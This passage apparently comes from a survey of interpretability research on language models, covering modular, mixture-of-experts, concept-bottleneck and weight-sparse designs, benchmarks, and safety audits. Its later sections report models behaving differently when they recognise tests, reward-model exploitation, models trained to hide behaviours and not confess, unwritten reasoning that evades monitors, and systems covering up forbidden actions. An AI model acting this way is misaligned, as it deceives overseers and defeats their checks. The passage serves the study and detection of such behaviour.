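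But the modules' names describe only what the designers intended. The modules train together on questions and answers, so training rewards a correct final answer no matter which module did the work. The "find" module could learn to mark everything to the left of the toaster, and "transform" could learn to leave the map unchanged. The answers would still be right even though both names were wrong. To make the names reliable, researchers also have to train the modules on intermediate results, for example by training "find" on the locations of toasters.

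The network can also bypass its modules. In the original design, the final answer combines the modules' output with the output of a recurrent network that reads the question. Because bananas are usually yellow, the recurrent network can guess a banana's colour from the question alone, so a correct answer doesn't show that any module found the colour. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin raises the same problem.

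*Systematic Generalization* (2018) describes a modular network that uses the same generic module for every step. Learned numbers, chosen for the question, control what the module does each time. The layout is still visible, but the steps no longer have names that suggest what they do.

According to the 2016 survey, module networks had different strengths and weaknesses from their rivals on questions about photographs, and their explicit structure helped them generalise on an artificial dataset of shapes. These performance results don't show whether module networks are more readable than rivals that perform equally well. The design also depends on questions whose grammar suggests a layout for the modules, and most of the text that a language model has to continue doesn't provide such a layout.

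### Experts chosen by a router

Many large language models have a different kind of modular structure, which they use mainly to save computing. A mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP layer. For each token, a small network called a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is:

output = sum over selected experts i of g(i) × E(i)

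Here E(i) is the output of expert i, and g(i) is the weight that the router gives it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can record which experts in each layer processed a token with almost no extra work. But a router that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections in every layer, so the record explains little unless researchers also know what the experts do.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) first tested whether neurons inside experts are easier to read than those in dense models. They trained probes on 12 models to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, using between 1 and 64 neurons per probe. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, the concept has something close to its own neuron. This was often true in the experts, while probes on dense models usually needed more neurons. The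 advantage was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts for each token. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent of its experts, were easier to read than those in Mixtral, which runs 25 percent.

The probes may exaggerate the difference between mixture-of-experts and dense models. Herbst and colleagues probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They probed neurons in dense layers using all the tokens. They also reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more chances to do well. These choices may help explain why Cammarata found neurons in the two kinds of model about equally readable.

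The study matched models by the number of weights active per token, not by how well they predicted text, so the models were not equally capable either. The advantage of mixtures of experts did not come just from having more weights in total, because OLMoE, with 7 billion weights of which 1 billion are active, had cleaner neurons than the dense OLMo model with 7 billion. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compared models with similar loss and also found cleaner features in mixtures of experts, but it used toy networks trained on artificial data.

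Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts. They collected texts on which an expert added the largest vectors to the residual stream and asked a language model to describe in one sentence what the expert does. A second language model used the description to distinguish new texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

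Few of the experts covered a broad subject such as biology. Most handled narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or continuing text about the administrative divisions of Iran. To test the descriptions further, the researchers wrote sentences in which a particular expert should raise the score of a particular word. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert for idioms should be active at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". They tested 30 experts on 20 sentences each. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the word's score, and often it was first. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select it 80 percent of the time.

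These results show that the descriptions predict when an expert is active and what it adds. They don't show how much the model depends on the expert, because the researchers calculated the expert's contribution to the score but didn't test the model with the expert removed. The descriptions also don't explain how an expert computes its output. Suppose the router sends the last token of the Dallas prompt to an expert on American geography. The routing would be the same whether that expert looked up the capital of Texas or had stored Dallas and Austin as a pair. Routing also covers only the MLP layers, so it leaves out the attention heads that carry information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt.

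Some mixtures of experts, such as Monet and MoE-X, were designed to have readable experts. Herbst and colleagues argue that ordinary mixtures of experts already have some of the properties sought in these designs. Companies use mixtures of experts anyway, so this readability requires nothing extra. It makes the parts easier to catalogue but does not explain how they work together.

### Predictions made from named concepts

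A concept bottleneck makes some of a network's intermediate results readable. The first part of the network converts an input into a list of concepts that people have named, and the second part predicts the answer from that list. A network that identifies birds might first estimate the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. A person can read these estimates, correct one and see whether the predicted species changes.

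Information beyond the named concepts can pass through the bottleneck, because small differences in each estimate can encode it. A person might read both 0.91 and 0.93 as "red wings", while the second half of the network uses the difference to detect whether there is water in the background. Researchers call this leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit can predict its concept well and still carry information about other things. They propose a training penalty on any information in a unit that isn't needed to represent its concept.

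A list of concepts can also omit information the task requires. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a strict bottleneck discards this information and often loses accuracy. Many designs therefore add a side channel for information the concepts don't cover, but some of the reasoning can then bypass the concepts through that channel. The problem is especially hard for language models, which have to write about a wide range of subjects. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of such models.

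The most detailed example is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always predicting the next one. A concept module between the last transformer layer and the unembedding matrix splits each final vector h into three parts:

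h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

The named part is a sum of learned directions, one for each of more than 33,000 concepts, each scaled by how strongly the model detects that concept. To train these directions, the researchers used an automated system to label over a trillion tokens of text with concepts, passage by passage. The unnamed part works the same way, but the model learns its roughly 100,000 concepts without labels. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each vector.

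Because the unembedding matrix only takes weighted sums, the score of any output token is also the sum of three contributions. Suppose the named concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones add 4, and the remainder subtracts 1, for a total of 6. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, ignoring signs, which here is (3 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 1), or 87.5 percent.

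The real average was 87.6 percent for the base model and 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions. But these figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so they don't show how much of a prediction goes through the named ones. After training, researchers have to work out what the unnamed concepts mean, as they would with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding an unnamed concept for British spelling and another for broken Unicode characters.

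The split is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the other two parts miss. Its exactness is therefore no evidence that the names are right, and the same is true of attribution graphs with error terms. The words that each named direction promotes are better evidence. A language model rated how well these words fit the concept's name, giving an average of about 3.8 out of 5.

Madsen and colleagues also tried to make the model write about a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activations. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tried never became active in the concept module, whatever strength they used. So even when the model used a named direction for its predictions, adding that direction didn't always steer its writing. They then briefly trained the model to respond to such changes and made other adjustments, after which the average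 score for expressing the intended concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

To limit leakage, the researchers often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels during training, which gave the estimates less chance to carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the measured overlap almost doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions.

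To measure how the module affects capability, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using the same data and a wide range of amounts of compute. They conclude that the module reduces capability slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. But this trend is harder to interpret because the list of concepts was the same size for every model, so it made up about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest models and 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

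The full-size model, Steerling-8B, scored lower on average than models from other developers that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8 for six other base models. After instruction training, the gap was larger on a different set of benchmarks, where Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 and five other models averaged 45.4. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these gaps don't measure how much the concepts lower Steerling-8B's scores.

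Removing the remainder reduces performance more clearly. In a test with a smaller model, every prediction then came entirely from the concepts, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from about 36 to 31 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

For multi-step reasoning, the main limitation is that the module receives a vector only after the transformer has finished nearly all its work. If a concept for Texas contributes to the answer "Austin", that doesn't show that the model identified the state first and then used it to find the capital. The concept could have become active because of the answer. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. Their design gives an exact account of the last step, but researchers would have to study the earlier ones with the same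 tools as in any other transformer.

### Models that pass each other text

Another way to limit leakage is to replace the numbers in the bottleneck with words. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model writes several captions about an image's features, and a separate model predicts the image's label from the captions alone. The system uses an existing captioning model without further training, so the two models can't jointly learn to encode hidden information in the captions.

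*Chat-CBM* (2025) uses an existing language model as the second stage. The model receives the concepts as words, and users can correct, add or remove concepts, or give the model general guidance.

A single model that writes out a chain of thought can still get the answer from its activations without using the text. With two separate models, if the second receives only the captions, all its information about the image has to come through them. Similarly, if a model that names capitals receives only the word "Texas" from another model, an overseer can change the message to "California" and should get "Sacramento". But if the second model also sees the original question about Dallas, its answer no longer has to depend on the message, because it could use the city's name directly.

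Even a strict separation between models makes only the messages between them readable. Each model is usually a dense network or a mixture of experts, and the reasons for a message remain inside the model that wrote it. For example, one model might summarise job applications for another that decides whom to interview. The first could be biased against applicants from a particular school and describe their experience less enthusiastically. That bias would then affect the interview decisions, even though the summaries never mentioned the school.

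A message can also carry information that people miss. A classifier trained on captions might learn that a phrase tends to appear with one kind of bird, even if the phrase has nothing to do with birds. And the second model can't use anything the message omits, which can reduce accuracy, just as a short list of concepts can. Longer messages reduce this loss but take more work to check. Models' written reasoning could also become less legible in general.

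### Networks with almost all weights at zero

Modules, experts and bottlenecks make the boundaries between parts visible, and weight-sparse training aims to make the inside of those parts readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero at once. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the network or combine signals from many sources.

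One comparison of sparse and dense models used 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still perform the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. In models with about the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense ones. Removing a sparse circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

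This comparison is more informative than most because it holds capability equal, at least as measured by loss. But it favours sparse models by describing both kinds of model in terms of their neurons and other basic units. A dense circuit might look smaller if described in terms of features or the pieces from a parameter decomposition, though Gao and colleagues would object that such units hide complicated computations of their own.

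The clearest example from the sparse networks is a circuit of 12 parts and 9 connections that closes strings of text in Python. A string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening mark, and another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where a positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

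The components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the task uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could find such a circuit by following its connections, without first knowing the task. A dense model has too many connections for this to be practical.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two of 10 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.2. If two of 40 are, the average is 0.05, although the list is nested just as deeply. This suggests that the sparse model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also made the sparse model fail. Correctly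 predicting failures on new kinds of input is strong evidence for an explanation, and few studies of dense language models provide it.

The circuit closest to a two-hop question tracks a variable's type. If the code contains "current = set()" and, several lines later, "current" again, the model has to continue with ".add" because the variable is a set. If the variable were a string, it would have to continue with "+=". A head in layer 4 copies the name "current" to the position of "set()". A head in layer 6 then finds the position marked with that name and copies the type from there to the last position. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account than of the one for quotation marks. The relevant channels have 100 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt they could have understood the circuit without knowing the task. They chose these three tasks because the tasks looked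 simple, and each took about a day of work.

### Doubts about sparse circuits

A later LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduces the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the full models compute. This is plausible, because the search accepts any small set of parts that does the task when the others are frozen. The verifier used by Hadad and colleagues and the adversarial removals used by Bushnaq and colleagues revealed similar weaknesses in circuits from ordinary networks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a form of causal scrubbing. The failures on long lists are more convincing evidence that a circuit is faithful, because the full model made them too.

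Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight in an MLP layer to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure how much of the damage this repairs.

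Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and the proposed rule is that the weight matters after verbs of speaking. If restoring the weight only there reduces the increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80 percent of the effect. Restoring it only at other positions should then make little difference. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75 percent of the effect, the other positions account for at most 25 percent, and the rule applies to no more than half of all positions. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rules reliably passed on new text.

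| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15% |
| Sparse story model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | general text | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most useful because they have the same architecture and training text. It suggests that sparse training makes individual weights several times more likely to have a simple description. But models with the same architecture can differ in capability, and about 90 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model still failed the test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

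The greatest obstacle to using sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same capability. This is partly because chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little work. Wider sparse models improve the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but the researchers could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as unsolved.

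### What each design recovers

The table compares the designs by the four degrees of recovery. The last column shows whether researchers have compared each design's readability with that of an equally capable dense network.

| Design | Where a step happens | What it represents | How steps produce one answer | Algorithm for all inputs | Equal capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | found by patching | partly, with probes and lenses | partial traces for some prompts | only in small networks | – |
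| Neural module network | set by the layout | attention maps, if modules do their named jobs | between modules only | hidden inside modules | no |
| Mixture of experts | router shows which experts ran | short descriptions of experts | not from routing alone | no | only in toy networks |
| Concept bottleneck in Steerling-8B | last step only | named and unnamed concepts | last step only | no | no |
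| Models passing text | which model did it | the messages | between models only | hidden inside models | no |
| Weight-sparse transformer | visible in the circuit | yes, for simple tasks | yes, for simple tasks | close, for a few narrow tasks | yes, by loss |

Only sparse training has brought researchers close to recovering a full algorithm from a language model, and it requires by far the most compute of these designs. The others mostly help researchers locate and read steps, which is also what existing methods do best in dense networks. None of these studies tested whether a design makes it easier to trace how a model answers a question like the one about Dallas, where both facts are stored in the weights.

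### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

Since companies are unlikely to accept a hundredfold increase in computing, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewards bridges that let a run switch between the models partway through and still end with nearly the same prediction as the dense model.

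They tested this on a dense model with four layers. In the matching sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes double from single quotation marks. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon also worked, but less strongly.

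Like any replacement model, the sparse model might match the dense model's activations but compute them differently. The two successful changes show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Researchers can also show this kind of effect with directions from a probe. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

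Bridges could still be useful for explaining part of a model's behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of examples that matters for safety, such as cases of deception. This would need far less compute than explaining everything the dense model does, but it could miss mechanisms that operate only outside those examples.

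## How the methods score on tests and in safety work

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a trained model directly, because nobody knows what algorithm the model uses. Instead, they can build a model whose algorithm is known in advance and see whether a method finds it. They can also apply the method to a practical task, such as uncovering a model's hidden misbehaviour, and measure whether it helps.

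### Models with a planted algorithm

Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, turns programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP is a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. For example, a program might report what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the resulting transformer, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers up to the current position. On the tokens "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The weights come from the program instead of training, so researchers know what each one is for.

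Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled *TracrBench*, a set of 121 such programs with their transformer weights. They had hoped language models would write the programs, but GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people had to write many of them.

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and normally give each variable its own entries in the residual stream, so a method can do well on them without handling overlapping features. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses training to build the algorithm into the network. The researchers assign each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network, then train the network to give correct answers and to respond as the algorithm predicts when they swap activations between runs.

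These two rewards still allow the network to develop a second route to the answer outside the planned circuit. A method that found this route would be right about the network but would lose points. *InterpBench* therefore adds a third requirement, that parts outside the circuit must not affect the output. This largely rules out rival explanations, at least for the swaps used in training.

Planting the circuit makes it simple to score a method. Suppose a network has 200 connections, 10 of them in the planted circuit, and a method returns 12, of which 9 are correct. The method has found 90 percent of the circuit, and 75 percent of the connections it returned are correct. Both numbers depend on how many connections the method returns, so it is fairer to score its ranking of all 200. There are 10 × 190 = 1,900 ways to pair a connection in the circuit with one outside it. If the method ranks the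 one in the circuit higher in 1,805 of these pairs, it scores 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

A method that fails this kind of test probably shouldn't be trusted on a large model. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work there, because the test's designers gave each variable a definite place in the network, and ordinary training may not.

### A shared benchmark for circuits and variables

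*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods mainly on ordinary language models. It covers five models and four tasks, including sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures what a proposed circuit can do.

In the first track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance. Software keeps the top-ranked share and gives all the others the values they would have on a different prompt. It then compares the circuit with the full model:

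faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a score difference between the right answer and a wrong one, as in activation patching. Suppose the difference is 4 for the full model and −2 when no connection is kept. A method's circuits might then score as follows:

| Connections kept | Score difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
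| 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The circuit with 5 percent of the connections favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because it leaves out parts that push towards other answers. The six-piece explanation of "The princess lost" had the same flaw. Whether this counts for or against a method depends on what researchers want, so the benchmark has two metrics. One is essentially the average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, here 0.9, and rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, here about 0.23, and rewards circuits that behave like the model. The second metric is more relevant to recovering a model's reasoning.

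Two families of methods did best in this track. One estimates each connection's importance from gradients, as attribution patching does. The other learns a mask, which assigns each connection a number that training pushes towards zero unless the task needs it. Neither metric tests the circuits against an adversary, so a high score doesn't rule out the failures that Hadad and colleagues found with their verifier.

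The second track tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Each method splits an activation into features and selects those expected to hold the variable. The benchmark swaps those features between runs and measures how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *MIB* reports that distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for a rotation that makes such swaps succeed, performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons.

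DAS has an advantage here because it is trained on swaps much like those in the test. Makelov and colleagues showed that it can also find a direction that changes the output through a normally dormant path. Someone has to name the variable in advance, so DAS is unsuitable for finding a step that nobody has thought of. The comparison between sparse autoencoders and neurons is more informative, since neither was fitted to the swaps, and its result counts against the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

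### Comparing lenses

Lenses have multiplied so quickly that MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publishes a table to help people choose one. WorkspaceBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests lenses meant to read the concepts a model is reasoning with. A guide to the many variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), recommends the benchmark's list of what such a lens should be able to do.

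Developers have mostly compared lenses on their own tests, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey did with the J++ lens. The two have released their code and lenses, along with a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B, the open model on which Nanda's team had trouble reproducing the results for multi-step reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check whether those results are easier to reproduce with the better J++ lens.

A prompt with a known intermediate step can show how often a lens misses that step, but it is less useful for measuring how often the lens reports steps the model didn't take. If the step is "Texas", a benchmark can give a lens full marks for ranking "Texas" fifth, whatever four words it ranks higher. Someone auditing a model doesn't know which of the five words is the real step.

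### Signs of hidden motives in audits

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for reasoning that Anthropic's models had left out of their answers. In alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might behave badly, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readouts when the written output contained no such deliberation. When Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results in another prompt, the lens showed that it had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions in text that a model reads.

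Sometimes the readouts contained "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the situation as a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the test doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere. When the researchers removed these representations, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. The removal is better evidence than the words that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, since a model could represent "fictional" simply because the scenario reads like fiction, without this changing what it does.

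A simpler method had already produced evidence of the same problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a strategy statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Anthropic researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector, a direction that they subtract from the activations to suppress a concept. When they used it to partly suppress the model's awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

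Both interventions could have side effects. Subtracting a direction might damage a model's judgement in general, which might also make it behave worse. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that the lost awareness caused the change in behaviour. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size is a useful control, because any general damage should appear there too.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training, and its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers knew the right answer in both cases, as they do with a planted circuit, and the words fit it well. But someone who already knows what a model was trained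 to do can much more easily recognise that these words are important.

The most unusual application is a training method. If models reason with representations of things they might say, then changing what a model would say might change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training had never directly rewarded that behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the readouts, and removing them undid most of the improvement. Because the account predicted this result, it is stronger support than a list of suggestive words.

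Outsiders can't repeat these audits because Anthropic keeps the weights private, but they can run the lens on open models. Elie's *J-space, open models* measures how far ahead the lens directions influence the output, when they form in training and whether they transfer between models. It doesn't test whether a readout can expose a hidden motive. An AI model designed many of the experiments and ran them with little supervision, and Elie, who claims no expertise in the field, warns that the designs may not make sense to a specialist.

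### Comparisons with simpler tools

Researchers have put more effort into sparse autoencoders than into most other methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and in 2025 published negative results on practical tasks. An ordinary probe can rely on any quirk of its training data, such as the length of harmful requests, and then fail on requests of another kind. The team had predicted that a probe limited to a few readable features would have less opportunity to do this and so would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, which means removing a piece of knowledge from a model.

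*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes some of the lost time to how the team measured progress. For months, the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features. Better designs kept improving this measure, but nobody knew how to tell from a smaller error what the features were good for. The practical tasks showed this much sooner.

Despite these results, the team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as features for whether a model knows about a person, or a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. When researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples and using a simpler method. The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 fit this advice, since the autoencoders did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts.

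Anthropic ran a broader comparison with AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours. The behaviours fall into 14 categories, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to confess when asked directly. An AI agent investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools.

The most effective tools overall used a second language model to write many varied prompts, so that the agent could observe how the target responded without looking inside it. Tools that read the target's internals sometimes helped, but mainly on the easier targets. This is disappointing for interpretability, because help is least needed there.

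The comparison favours prompting in one way, because each hidden behaviour shows up in the model's output once someone finds the right prompt. Prompting would reveal much less about an intermediate step that never reaches the output, or about a motive that a model conceals whenever it detects signs of a test. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about how to find unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence about how to find the reasoning behind it.

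### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

Prompting a model and reading its chain of thought take little effort, so the case for looking inside models depends partly on how much those methods miss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI forecast in May.

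One of these properties is that a model must write out its working to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

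Anthropic has seen the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that some architecture changes, as well as better pretraining, strengthen unwritten reasoning. Its researchers call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to oversee, but they expect that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

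These results show what models can solve without writing out their steps, though a model with that ability may still write them out when allowed to. Interpretability is far behind this ability. Its best evidence about hidden reasoning comes from questions that combine two facts and sums with three operations. Researchers have not traced a model's reasoning through its layers on any problem that would take a student anything like 40 minutes. The difficulty of the problems models can solve without written steps has also recently grown much faster than the length of the reasoning chains researchers can trace.

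### Whether to keep pursuing full recovery

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Under its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, find a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Such tasks include suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The prediction task means the approach still has room for research aimed at understanding.

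The team gives reasons of two kinds. Some are about evidence. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own included, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles that had not gone away:

- Features overlap, including across layers.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to read.
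- Models now sample long chains of text and call outside tools, so a single forward pass is a smaller part of what they do.
- Designs that are readable from the start remain too expensive for the most advanced models.

The other reasons are about time. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and thinks there is a significant chance that AGI will arrive within two to five. It also accepts that ambitious goals might be reached with more time and investment, and describes reverse engineering as one bet among several. The team shifted because progress was slow and because of its judgement about what is worth doing next, not because full recovery had been shown to be impossible.

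Nanda, who co-wrote the statement, has been blunter elsewhere. In an introduction to an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Nanda has long experience of the work, but his view is a forecast and could be wrong.

Anthropic's change of priorities, which Lindsey explained on 3 December 2026, has more to do with urgency. Its team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't verbalise and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey points to recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out quickly what a model was "thinking" at the time. Models are also doing more reasoning that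 they don't write down, which makes the work more urgent. These reasons for working on something else first don't show that decomposition fails. The team still does basic research, including on how to describe a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

In the AI Alignment Forum discussion of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one commenter on the DeepMind statement objects to making research justify itself by near-term tasks, because it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change, especially before they had the theories. The DeepMind team replies in effect that a field can fool itself for years without such tasks, and its own experience with sparse autoencoders is a fair example. The disagreement is partly about whether interpretability already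 has something like a theory to develop or only a collection of tools.

The most optimistic case for continuing comes from Goodfire, where some researchers decompose a model's weights and others study its neurons. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, researchers can directly observe the network and experiment on it, and AI agents can run far more experiments than people could. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, but presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

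These findings are newer than DeepMind's list of obstacles and bear on the first two items. If overlap is less of a problem inside neurons, researchers have less need for autoencoders and can avoid their errors. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to follow a concept through a model. Self-repair, long chains of tool use, and working out how a large number of readable parts combine into one answer remain as difficult as before.

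According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has nonetheless discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Backing from OpenAI could give the ambitious programme a much larger trial than it has had so far.
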